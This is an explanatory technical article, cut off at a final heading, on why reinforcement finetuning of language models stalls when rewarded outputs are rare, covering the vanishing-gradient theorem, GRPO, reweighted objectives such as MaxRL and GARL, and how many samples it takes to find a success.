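# Why reinforcement finetuning can fail on tasks unlike a language model's pretraining text

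## How reinforcement finetuning depends on what the model already writes

Reinforcement finetuning adapts a language model to a task after its initial training on a large body of text. The model writes outputs for an input, a reward function scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Developers use it to align models with human preferences and to improve their mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Researchers also call it RL post-training, or RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) when an automatic checker supplies the score.

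Reinforcement finetuning trains a model only on outputs that the model itself produces. If every output the pretrained model is at all likely to give for some input earns roughly the same low reward, the scores hold almost no information about which output to prefer, and one would expect training to leave the reward about where it was. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) stated this expectation in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024, and tied it to a theorem about gradients that shrink towards zero. They wrote that the problem can arise when the text of the task differs from the pretraining text, or when the training tries to reverse something the model already does. Their claim is about what the pretrained model is likely to do with some inputs of such a task.

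In a hypothetical example, a prompt consists of a short story followed by a question about it. The pretraining text contained a lot of fiction and few reading-comprehension exercises, so the model usually continues the story. It answers the question only once in 10,000 samples, and that answer is correct. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so the success probability p is 0.0001. Razin and colleagues found that a pretrained model often just continued the input when they read its outputs on two real datasets. These were NarrativeQA, which pairs questions with passages of text, and ToTTo, where the task is to describe a table in one sentence.

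### From next-token prediction to expected reward

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a number (a logit) for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Pretraining adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to give a high probability to each next token in the corpus. The resulting model, before any finetuning for a task, is called the pretrained model or base model. To produce an output, a program draws a token from the model's next-token distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole output $y$ for an input $x$ is therefore the product of its token probabilities, $p_\theta(y|x) = \prod_l p_\theta(y_l|x, y_{<l})$.

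The softmax computes probabilities from exponentials, which are never zero, so a correct answer is always possible in principle. But an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. An answer of ten tokens, each with a one in ten chance, comes up about once in ten billion samples.

Supervised finetuning (SFT) starts from example outputs that somebody has collected, and minimises $-\ln p_\theta(y|x)$ over them. Reinforcement finetuning needs no example outputs. Its goal is a high expected reward, the average score over everything the model might write for the input:

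$$V(x;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]$$

Differentiating this gives the policy gradient ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a model that chooses actions, here outputs):

$$\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y|x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more probable. SFT moves along the same kind of direction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, writes both methods as one formula in which the source of the outputs and the coefficient on each direction can vary. In SFT, the outputs come from a human-selected dataset and the coefficient is always 1, while in reinforcement methods the outputs come from the model and the coefficient depends on the reward.

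In the story example, a correct answer written by a person gets full weight in SFT, however improbable it is under the model. In the expected reward, the same answer has a weight of only 0.0001, because that is the probability that the model writes it.

### What happens in one training step

There are too many possible outputs to sum over, so the algorithm estimates the policy gradient from samples. It draws some inputs, has the current model write outputs for them, scores the outputs, takes a small step in the estimated direction, and repeats with the updated model.

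When Razin and colleagues wrote their paper, the usual algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO multiplies each direction by an advantage, which is the reward of an output minus the reward expected for that input. Subtracting the expected reward makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average, but it typically requires training a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict that reward. PPO also clips the ratio between an output's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to change that probability much based on one batch.

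*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does away with the second network. For each input it samples a group of outputs, 64 of them in that paper's own runs, and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers".

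If a model makes eight attempts at one problem and two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the step makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight fail, the mean reward is 0 and so is every advantage, so the attempts contribute nothing to the step. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid 0/0.) The same happens when all eight succeed, but this is harmless because there was little left to learn.

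*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives an exact formula for the update when rewards are 0 or 1. If k of the G attempts in a group are correct, the update equals $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ times the difference between the average direction of the correct attempts and that of the wrong ones. The multiplier is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.5 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous group. A single success in eight gives 0.33, two thirds of the maximum, so even a lone success produces a substantial update. The difficulty in the story example is getting one. At p = 0.0001, only about one group of eight in 1,250 would contain a correct answer, and the rest would produce no update.

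Unanimous groups are common even in mathematics, where pretraining is strong. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on maths problems. They found that 28–45% of groups were either all right or all wrong. Across 245 runs, a higher rate of unanimous groups early in training correlated with lower final accuracy ($R^2 = 0.617$). This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the runs also differed in model size and problem difficulty, and either could affect both the rate and the accuracy.

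A common response is to discard such groups. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, keeps sampling until the batch holds only prompts with some successes and some failures. This keeps the batch useful, but *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that sampling the discarded prompts still takes computation. The method also does nothing for the prompts it discards, and it would discard almost all of a dataset made up of prompts like the story example.

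A group of failures can still change the model's parameters. GRPO usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from a reference model, and *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that this term remains when the advantages are all zero. The penalty pulls the parameters back towards the reference model but carries no information about the task.

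The zero also depends on comparing the attempts with their own average, and an algorithm can use a fixed baseline instead. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives every wrong attempt an advantage of −1, whatever the other attempts score, so when a whole group fails, training pushes down the probability of every attempt in it. On average this does raise pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. But the size of the update is proportional to the gradient of p, and with p at 0.0001 that gradient is likely to be very small. In the example, eight continuations of the story become a little less probable, and most of the freed probability presumably goes to other continuations of it.

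### From mismatch to a weak update

The expectation rests on a chain of steps, each of which is plausible but can fail. If the task differs from the pretraining text (a distribution mismatch), the outputs that the model is likely to give all earn low rewards. The rewards for that input then barely vary, so the reward standard deviation is small and the update is weak. In the story example, the reward standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, about 0.01, while the largest possible value is 0.5.

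A mismatch between a task and the pretraining text does not always make rewards uniformly low. Models generalise, so a model may still answer a prompt correctly one time in twenty even if the prompt's layout hardly occurs in the corpus. At that rate (p = 0.05), about a third of groups of eight attempts contain a success, which gives GRPO a learning signal. The signal depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the model places on high-quality outputs, and the similarity between the task and the pretraining text is only a rough guide to coverage. A model can also fail every attempt at a hard olympiad problem written in ordinary textbook prose, with no mismatch of style.

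Even when a model rarely succeeds, its failures can earn different rewards if the reward is dense, meaning it gives partial credit. A sparse reward gives credit only for full success, so all failures score the same. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single competition problem that it initially solved in 3.9% of samples. Its success rate rose to about 10% with a sparse reward and to 92% with credit for each of five intermediate results. This shows that partial credit can help a model learn a problem it rarely solves. But the researchers tested only one problem and knew its solution when they designed the partial credit, so the result is little evidence of how easily this could be done on a new task.

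The last link, from a small standard deviation to a weak update, is the firmest, because Razin and colleagues proved it for the expected gradient on a single input. They add that Adam, the usual optimiser, does not solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and the input's share of that gradient stays negligible. But inputs share parameters, so training on one can change the model's output on another. If the batch also holds stories after which the model answers one question in five, training on those may teach it to answer questions after stories generally, and p could rise on the original input even though that input's own gradient was negligible.

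### An unfamiliar format, a rarely expressed skill, missing knowledge

"The task differs from the pretraining text" covers at least three different conditions, and a success rate near zero does not tell them apart.

In the story example, the model may be able to work out the answer, but the format is unfamiliar. Nothing in the prompt marks it as an exercise, so the model continues it as fiction. A simple test is to rewrite the prompt or put a solved example before it. If p rises sharply, the model already had the ability to solve the task.

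Sometimes the format is fine and the model has the skill but rarely uses it. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing one exact line, the box of chocolates quote from the film *Forrest Gump*. With a sparse reward, Qwen2-7B went from writing it in 3.5% of samples before training to 99.9% after. Qwen3-8B never wrote it in 10,000 samples before the same training, and still never wrote it afterward. The line is so well known that Qwen3-8B's pretraining text very probably contained it too. If so, the two models differed in how readily they produced the line, and having learned it was not enough for the training to work.

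Missing knowledge is the hardest condition, because rewording the prompt cannot bring out a fact or technique that the model never acquired, and more sampling helps only by luck. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) examines a mild case, where reinforcement finetuning almost works but the base model lacks some specific capability. The study collected short word sequences that recur in a model's failed outputs, used them to retrieve related text, and continued pretraining on that text. Final accuracy improved over matched controls when this step came before mid-training, which is next-token training on task-related text that often precedes reinforcement finetuning. The paper concludes that reinforcement finetuning could not have repaired these gaps from the model's own samples.

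The boundaries are blurry in practice, since a model can partly know a technique, and a strange format can make it rarely use a skill it has. The distinction still affects what to try, because a handful of demonstrations might fix a format problem, while missing knowledge calls for new training text.

### Reversing an existing behaviour

In the other situation that Razin and colleagues named, the text is familiar, but the reward favours the opposite of a firm habit the model has, such as always answering in a certain manner. If the habit is strong enough, nearly all the samples show it and earn the same low score, with the same consequences as in the first situation.

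Clay and colleagues deliberately trained four Qwen models against the film line until its measured probability was 0.00%. Reinforcement finetuning with a sparse reward then failed to bring the line back in any of them, including Qwen2-7B, which had learned it almost perfectly when it started unmodified. On the competition problem, a model trained away from the right answer also stayed at 0%, even with partial credit. Its average partial reward rose to about 0.6 as it relearned the intermediate steps, but it still didn't complete the solution. The task text was the same before and after the suppression, so the difference in outcome came from the model's starting probabilities.

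## Why the gradient shrinks when all likely outputs earn the same reward

The weak update in all these cases follows from a theorem by Razin and colleagues that bounds the size of an input's gradient in terms of the standard deviation of its reward. The bound is loose, but when the reward is 0 or 1, a short calculation gives the gradient's exact size and the weight that different training objectives put on a rare success.

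### The theorem

For rewards between −1 and 1, the theorem is

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L_{out}\,\gamma(x;\theta)\cdot \text{STD}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]^{2/3}$$

The left side is the length of the policy gradient for input $x$. On the right, $L_{out}$ is the number of tokens in an output, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward, $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(r-V)^2]}$, over the outputs that the model samples for $x$. The factor $\gamma$ measures how strongly the logits depend on the parameters. Each partial output has a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every parameter, and $\gamma$ is the largest factor by which any of these matrices can stretch a vector. Neither $L_{out}$ nor $\gamma$ depends on the reward, so if the standard deviation goes to zero while the other two stay fixed, the gradient also goes to zero.

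The expected reward $V$ does not appear on the right side. The gradient is therefore zero whether every output for an input scores −1 or every output scores 0.9, although only the first input has much room to improve. Earlier work had shown that gradients vanish when a softmax model gives almost the same output every time, but Razin and colleagues point out that language models rarely do that. The theorem applies even when a model can continue a story in millions of ways, as long as the continuations earn the same reward.

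The proof starts from the gradient of an output's log-probability, which is a sum with one term per token:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y|x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L_{out}} J_l^\top\,(e_{y_l} - p_l)$$

Here $J_l$ is the Jacobian at position $l$, $p_l$ is the vector of next-token probabilities, and $e_{y_l}$ has a 1 at the sampled token and 0 elsewhere. The bracket has length at most 2, so each token contributes at most $2\gamma$.

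Razin and colleagues then choose a threshold $c$ and treat outputs whose reward differs from the average by more than $c$ as outliers. Chebyshev's inequality limits the total probability of the outliers to $\text{STD}^2/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4L_{out}\gamma\,\text{STD}^2/c^2$ to the gradient. To bound the rest of the gradient, they replace each outlier's reward with the average and consider one token at a time. The gradient with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability times the change in expected reward from choosing that token. Every reward is now within $c$ of the average, so this change is at most $2c$, and the rest of the gradient is at most $2L_{out}\gamma c$. Setting $c = \text{STD}^{2/3}$ makes both bounds proportional to $\text{STD}^{2/3}$, and their coefficients, 4 and 2, add up to the 6 in the theorem.

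There is a shorter route, which gives a stronger bound. Probabilities sum to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y|x)$ over the model's own outputs is exactly zero, and one can subtract the constant $V$ from the reward without changing the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta V = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - V)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

Each log-probability gradient has length at most $2L_{out}\gamma$, and the average of $|r-V|$ is at most the reward's standard deviation, STD, so $\|\nabla_\theta V\| \le 2L_{out}\gamma\cdot\text{STD}$. When STD is below 1, it is smaller than $\text{STD}^{2/3}$. The gradient shrinks because raising the probability of one output lowers the probability of others, and if they all earn the same reward, the gains and losses cancel.

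SFT gives every example output full weight, so this cancellation doesn't occur, and the gradient can be large unless the model already fits the example well.

### Why PPO and Adam do not change this

The theorem is about the expected reward, while PPO maximises a clipped substitute. Razin and colleagues bounded the distance between the two gradients:

$$\|\nabla_\theta V_{PPO} - \nabla_\theta V\| \;\le\; \frac{12\,L_{out}\,\gamma}{\delta}\cdot \text{TV}$$

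TV is the total variation distance between the current model and the model that produced the batch. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in output probabilities. Clipping removes an output from the gradient once its probability ratio has moved by more than $\delta$ in the favoured direction. If the model has changed little overall, such outputs have little total probability, so removing them makes little difference.

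At the start of each PPO iteration the two models are identical, so TV is zero and the PPO gradient equals the plain one. Later in the iteration, the guarantee weakens quickly. With $\delta$ = 0.2 and a TV of 0.01, the extra term is $0.6\,L_{out}\gamma$, which is larger than the original theorem's entire bound for the story example. Clipping only removes terms, so it seems unlikely to turn a useless gradient into a useful one, but the proposition does not strictly rule this out. A similar result holds for PPO with a KL penalty instead of clipping.

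Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, and this divisor is the same for every input in the batch. If a batch contains one input with p = 0.3 and the story example with p = 0.0001, the formula derived below shows that their gradients include factors of 0.21 and 0.0001. Adam leaves the ratio between these factors, about 2,100 to 1, unchanged for each parameter.

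If every input in the dataset resembled the story example, Adam could in principle enlarge the tiny gradient they share. But with p at 0.0001, nearly every group would contain only failures, so the gradient computed from a group would usually be zero.

### The exact gradient for rewards of 0 or 1

With a 0/1 reward, the expected reward is just the success probability p. Let $g^+$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y|x)$ over rewarded outputs and $g^-$ its average over unrewarded ones, and let $\Delta = g^+ - g^-$. Only rewarded outputs contribute to the policy gradient, so

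$$\nabla_\theta p = p\,g^+$$

The overall average is zero, which means $p\,g^+ + (1-p)\,g^- = 0$. Solving for $g^-$ gives $\Delta = g^+/(1-p)$, and therefore

$$\nabla_\theta p = p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

Suk and Duan (2025) derive this identity in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* and call $\Delta$ the Gradient Gap. $\Delta$ is the direction that moves the model from failures towards successes, and the variance of the reward, $p(1-p)$, only scales it.

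GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the reward, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so its update is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\Delta$ if we ignore clipping, length normalisation and the noise of finite groups. Maximum likelihood maximises $\ln p$ instead of $p$, and its gradient is $(1-p)\,\Delta$ because $\nabla_\theta \ln p = \nabla_\theta p/p$. When an input has only one correct output, this gradient equals the SFT gradient for that output.

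For a given input, the gradients of all three objectives therefore point in the same direction and differ only in length. The table applies the formulas to the story example. Its last column gives the training time, in units of $1/\|\Delta\|^2$, needed to raise p from 0.0001 to 0.5, assuming exact gradients, a small learning rate and a constant $\|\Delta\|$.

| Objective | Weight on Δ | Weight at p = 0.0001 | Time to reach p = 0.5 |
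|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | p(1−p) | 0.0001 | about 10,000 |
| Expected reward divided by the standard deviation (GRPO) | √(p(1−p)) | 0.01 | about 200 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1−p | 1 | about 10 |

The standard deviation in the story example is 0.01, so the corresponding factor in Razin and colleagues' theorem is $0.01^{2/3}$, or about 0.046. That is more than 400 times the true weight of 0.0001. The theorem is correct, but it understates how much the gradient shrinks for 0/1 rewards. For an output of a thousand tokens, the factor $6L_{out}$ makes the bound even larger, so it is a poor predictor of the actual gradient. The theorem is useful because it covers any bounded reward, including partial credit.

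An input with a small reward standard deviation produces a small gradient, but a large standard deviation does not guarantee a useful one. $\Delta$ can still be small if successes and failures pull the parameters in nearly the same direction on average.

### How long it takes to leave a low success probability

With the plain expected reward, a small gradient also grows slowly at first, because a small p slows progress in two ways. The gradient is proportional to p, and a given movement of the parameters changes p by an amount proportional to p. Near zero, p therefore grows at a rate proportional to $p^2$. Under the assumptions of the table, raising p from 0.0001 to 0.0002 takes about half of the 10,000 units of time, and the average reward would look flat during that period. Under maximum likelihood, the growth rate is proportional to p, so each doubling takes about the same time and the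 climb needs only a dozen or so doublings.

Razin and colleagues proved that reinforcement finetuning can be much slower than supervised finetuning (SFT) for a simple linear classifier. The classifier has K possible labels, and its training inputs are orthonormal, meaning vectors of length one at right angles to each other. The correct label earns 1 and every other label earns −1. They consider an input that the model initially misclassifies, with equal probability on all the wrong labels, and measure the time until the correct label becomes the most probable. This time is at least of order $1/\text{STD}^2$ for reinforcement finetuning, where STD is the initial reward standard deviation of that input, and at most of order $\ln(1/\text{STD})$ for SFT. The analysis uses gradient flow, the limit of a very small learning rate, and gives both methods exact gradients, so failure to sample the correct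 label can't explain the slowness.

A linear classifier is a long way from a language model. Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, extended the slow half of the result to any differentiable model, provided that the gradient of $\ln p$ stays below some fixed length during training. They study a family of losses with a parameter q between 0 and 1, based on a generalised logarithm due to the physicist Constantino Tsallis:

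$$\ell_q = \frac{1 - p^{1-q}}{1-q}$$

At $q = 0$, $\ell_q$ is $1 - p$, so minimising it maximises the expected reward. As $q$ approaches 1, $\ell_q$ becomes $-\ln p$, the maximum-likelihood loss. The gradient of $\ell_q$ is the gradient of $1 - p$ multiplied by $p^{-q}$. Training on a single example with a small initial success probability $p_0$ takes time at least of order $p_0^{-(1-q)}/(1-q)$ for $q < 1$, and at least of order $\ln(1/p_0)$ for $q = 1$, to raise $p$ to a fixed target of at most one half. If the norm of the gradient of $\ln p$ also stays above a fixed positive value, these bounds are tight up to constants. GRPO's division by the standard deviation behaves like $q = 0.5$ when $p$ is small, so GRPO falls between the other two in the table.

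Lin and Ie use this to explain the standard order of training. SFT, which corresponds roughly to q = 1, quickly raises p from near zero, and reinforcement finetuning then continues at q = 0. Switching to q = 0 also limits the learning of wrong labels, which a high q speeds up because the factor $p^{-q}$ amplifies the gradient for improbable answers whether they are correct or not.

A larger learning rate could make up for the small weight, but giving the story example the weight it has under maximum likelihood would require raising the rate ten-thousandfold, which would enlarge the steps on every other input by the same factor. Suk and Duan constructed a problem in which every update points in a helpful direction, yet too large a constant step size makes the success probability fall at every step, eventually to zero. This shows only that collapse can happen, but a ten-thousandfold increase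 is far beyond what developers would consider safe.

### Objectives that give rare successes more weight

Changing the objective can change this weight. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms already do this. With 0/1 rewards, each algorithm performs gradient ascent on an increasing function of p, the probability of a correct answer. This function is p itself for the basic policy gradient, approximately $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ for GRPO, and approximately $\ln p$ for rejection sampling, which finetunes the model on its own correct samples.

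Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these functions to plain p. For a single question, the best solution under all of them is to put all the probability on correct answers, and over many questions the effect of the choice is hard to predict. Davis and Recht do acknowledge that the choice may affect the path of the optimisation. For inputs with a very low p, the difficulty lies entirely in that path, because the shared optimum is of little use if plain training would take a thousand times as long to reach it.

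Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm, MaxRL, on the logarithm. It rests on a series for $\ln p$:

$$\ln p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that k samples all fail. Maximising $\ln p$ therefore means improving pass@k for every k, with weight 1/k, whereas the plain expected reward includes only the k = 1 term. Plain reinforcement finetuning adds up the directions of the successful samples and divides by the number of samples N. MaxRL changes one line of code to divide by the number of successes, so a single success among 128 samples has weight 1 rather than 1/128.

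In experiments, MaxRL made the most difference where successes were rare at the start. One test trained an image classifier (a ResNet-50) on ImageNet with a reward of 1 for the right class. The plain policy gradient made almost no progress even with many samples per image, while MaxRL came close to ordinary supervised (maximum likelihood) training once it had enough samples. Another test trained a small transformer of about 3 million parameters to navigate mazes. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat RLOO with 128, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. (RLOO compares each sample with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation.)

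Tajwar and colleagues, however, gave the model a short supervised phase before the maze runs so that its success rate would not be zero. They tested larger language models, Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, which pretraining covers well. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks and improved pass@k over the base model in seven of eight comparisons. This is good evidence that the reweighting helps on hard problems in a familiar domain, but weaker evidence about tasks whose text hardly resembles the pretraining data.

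Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to rewards with partial credit. Any threshold turns such a reward into a yes-or-no event, namely whether an output scores above it. The expected reward is the average, over all thresholds from 0 to 1, of the probability of exceeding the threshold. Their objective averages the logarithms of these probabilities instead:

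$$J = \int_0^1 \ln \Pr(r > \tau)\,d\tau$$

Samples that clear a threshold split one unit of credit for it, so a sample gets more credit for clearing a threshold that few others clear. If four samples score 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8, the best gets seven times the weight of the second best, although its reward is only four times as large. In one maze experiment, the starting model succeeded in 0.01% of attempts, the same rate as in the story example, and the method learned the task where the expected-reward baselines failed. On a code-optimisation task, where the model has to make a program run faster, GRPO and RLOO collapsed into copying the input program. Training with the new objective kept producing faster programs, and the best of 1,024 samples achieved a 7.7-fold speedup. Copying the input illustrates the general danger, because it is a safe output with a mediocre reward, and once nearly all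 samples do it, the rewards stop varying.

### The limit set by sampling

The weights in the table assume that the algorithm knows the true gradient. A real algorithm estimates it from a group of samples. If all of them fail, MaxRL has no successes to average and skips the input, however large the weight in the table. Averaged over many groups, MaxRL with a series truncated to T terms multiplies the plain gradient by $(1-(1-p)^T)/p$, which is never more than T. In practice, Tajwar and colleagues set T to the group size minus one.

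For the story example with groups of eight, the amplification is therefore about 7 instead of 10,000, and the average weight on $\Delta$ is 0.0007 instead of 1. GRPO has the same problem. Bay and Yearick's formula for a lone success in eight, multiplied by the chance of getting one, gives an average weight of about 0.00026, which is only 2.6 times the plain weight and far below the 0.01 in the table. The ideal weights apply only when a group is large enough to contain several successes, which takes tens of thousands of samples at this $p$.

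Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, transform the rewards in a group so that training maximises pass@k for a chosen k. The gradient of pass@k is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times the gradient of p, the probability that a single sample is correct, so here too the amplification cannot exceed k. Davis and Recht argue that these algorithms cannot make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers: "No sophisticated implementation of policy gradient can circumvent this constraint."

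The engineer is an exception, and Lin and Ie make use of this. Their method, GARL, assumes that each question comes with a reference answer but no worked reasoning. The model samples a chain of reasoning, and the algorithm computes the probability that the model would give the reference answer after it. This probability is never exactly zero, so every sample provides some information even if the model never writes the answer. GARL averages these probabilities over the samples to estimate p and multiplies the gradient by the estimate raised to the power −q.

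They tested it on FinQA, which has numerical questions about financial reports, and on HotPotQA and MuSiQue, where questions require combining several facts. In the "cold start" runs, the models received no description of the task or the answer format, and GRPO's reward required the output to end with one exact string. For Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion parameters, the estimated success probability was at most $10^{-8}$ on every prompt in the first batch. The table gives the percentage of questions the trained model answered correctly in a single attempt.

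| Training of Qwen 3 0.6B | FinQA | HotPotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, cold start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GARL with q = 0, 0.25 or 0.5, cold start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GARL with q = 0.75, cold start | 30.5 | 53.4 | 27.5 |
| GARL with q = 1, cold start | 21.9 | 48.7 | 21.6 |
| GRPO with task instructions, exact-string reward | 17.6 | 48.5 | 19.8 |
| GRPO with task instructions, more lenient reward | 30.1 | 53.2 | 28.9 |

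GARL with a low q is the most informative row. At q = 0, it gets the same nonzero signal from every sample as at q = 0.75, yet it learned nothing. The small weight very likely explains this failure, since the signal was not missing. This is close to a direct test of the vanishing-gradient account in a language model. The q needed for learning varied by model. Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters needed 0.85, while Google's Gemma 4 E4B needed only 0.5 on two of the three datasets. Lin and Ie attribute this to different starting probabilities under a fixed training budget, which fits their theorem.

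The largest q was usually not the best. At q = 1, the gradient estimate is more biased when p is tiny, and the model learns wrong training answers faster. When Lin and Ie replaced 20% of the FinQA training answers with wrong ones, accuracy fell by about 6 points at q = 1 and by less than 1 at q = 0.75. Most of these figures come from single runs, but a jump from exactly zero to 30% or 50% is hard to attribute to chance.

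The last two rows of the table limit what one can conclude about harder kinds of mismatch. With instructions in the prompt, ordinary GRPO learned the same tasks about as well, at least with the lenient reward. The model could evidently already do much of each task but lacked information about the expected answer format. GARL therefore solved a format problem, and because it used reference answers, it is partly a supervised method. If a task has only an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for a program, GARL has no reference answer whose probability it could compute.

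### Help from other inputs

The theorem covers one input at a time, so it does not rule out that training on other inputs in the batch improves the model's outputs for that input. A small extension of the 0/1 calculation gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be.

Write $s_i$ for the gradient of $\ln p_i$ on input $i$, so that the plain gradient for that input is $p_i s_i$. A step along the gradient of input 2 changes the success probability of input 1 in proportion to

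$$p_1\,p_2\,(s_1\cdot s_2)$$

where the dot product measures how far the two inputs call for the same change in the parameters. Let input 1 be the story example, with $p_1$ = 0.0001, and let input 2 be an easier story, with $p_2$ = 0.2. The story example's own gradient contributes $p_1^2\|s_1\|^2$, or $10^{-8}\|s_1\|^2$. If the overlap $s_1\cdot s_2$ is even a tenth of $\|s_1\|^2$, input 2 contributes $2\times10^{-6}\|s_1\|^2$, which is 200 times as much. Almost all the early progress on the difficult input would then come from the easier one.

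Razin and colleagues' result on training times excludes this by assuming orthonormal inputs. In a linear model, the overlap between two inputs is proportional to their dot product, which is zero for orthonormal inputs. Lin and Ie remark that interference between examples cannot make training faster than the speed limit for a single example. This follows when every example starts with a tiny $p$, because no $p_2$ is large enough to help, but it does not hold for a mixed batch like the one above, where $p_2$ is 2,000 times $p_1$.

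The overlap can also be negative, and then training on the easier input makes the model worse at the difficult one. The theory doesn't determine the overlap's sign or size for a real language model. Presumably it is large when two inputs need the same change of format, and small when the difficult input needs a fact that the others don't involve. A near-zero reward standard deviation is therefore much more worrying when it affects the whole dataset than when it affects a tenth of the inputs and the rest resemble them.

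## How many attempts it takes to find a rewarded output

An objective such as MaxRL gives a rare success full weight, but the model must first produce one, which can take many attempts.

Suppose each output for an input succeeds independently with probability p. All N outputs in a group then fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that the group contains at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

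*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to describe the learning signal at the start of training, before progress on easy prompts can help with harder ones. In the story example, where p is 0.0001, a group of 16 contains a success 0.16% of the time, or about once in 625 groups. The table gives the chance for other values.

| Success probability p | Group of 16 | Group of 64 | Group of 1,024 | Samples for an even chance of one success |
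|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56% | 96% | almost 100% | 14 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 47% | almost 100% | 69 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 64% | 693 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.64% | 9.7% | 6,931 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 0.0064% | 0.1% | 693,147 |

When Np is small, a group's chance of containing a success is roughly Np, so doubling the group size doubles both that chance and the number of samples it takes. At p = 0.0001, 100,000 samples yield about ten groups with a success, whether the groups have 16 outputs or 1,024. At p = 0.05, the same number of samples yields about 3,500 successful groups of 16 but only about 1,500 of 64, because many of the larger groups contain several successes.

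GRPO also needs a failure in the group. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of mixed rewards as $1-p^N-(1-p)^N$. In the story example, the extra term $p^N$ is $10^{-64}$, which is negligible. But one success probably isn't enough. In the synthetic puzzles of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026), a run had an even chance of learning a rare action when the expected number of successful groups was about 35. At the story example's rate of one successful group in 625, that would take about 22,000 groups.

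### Negligible probability and zero probability

A softmax model gives every output a nonzero probability, so the obstacle to finding a rewarded output is the number of samples required. If the probability of success is p = 0.0001, a success takes 10,000 samples on average, which is a lot for one prompt but possible. If the answer is 100 tokens long and the model samples each correct token with probability 1/2, a success takes about $10^{30}$ samples, which is too many for any training run. Sampling with less compute would make some rarer outputs possible to find, but it wouldn't help if their probability were exactly zero.

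When an output has a probability of exactly zero, the sampling program is the cause. Many programs apply a top-k filter, which keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, or a top-p filter, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. If a correct answer needs a token that the filter removes, the model can't produce that answer in any number of samples.

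Sampling cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a small one. If n samples all fail, the success probability p could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. Before training, Qwen3-8B never wrote the *Forrest Gump* line in 10,000 samples, so p could be up to 0.0003. At that rate, about one in 200 groups of 16 samples would contain the line. When people say a model cannot do something, they therefore often mean only that nobody sampled enough to see it, which has a different remedy from a true inability.

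### The cost of exploring from a base model

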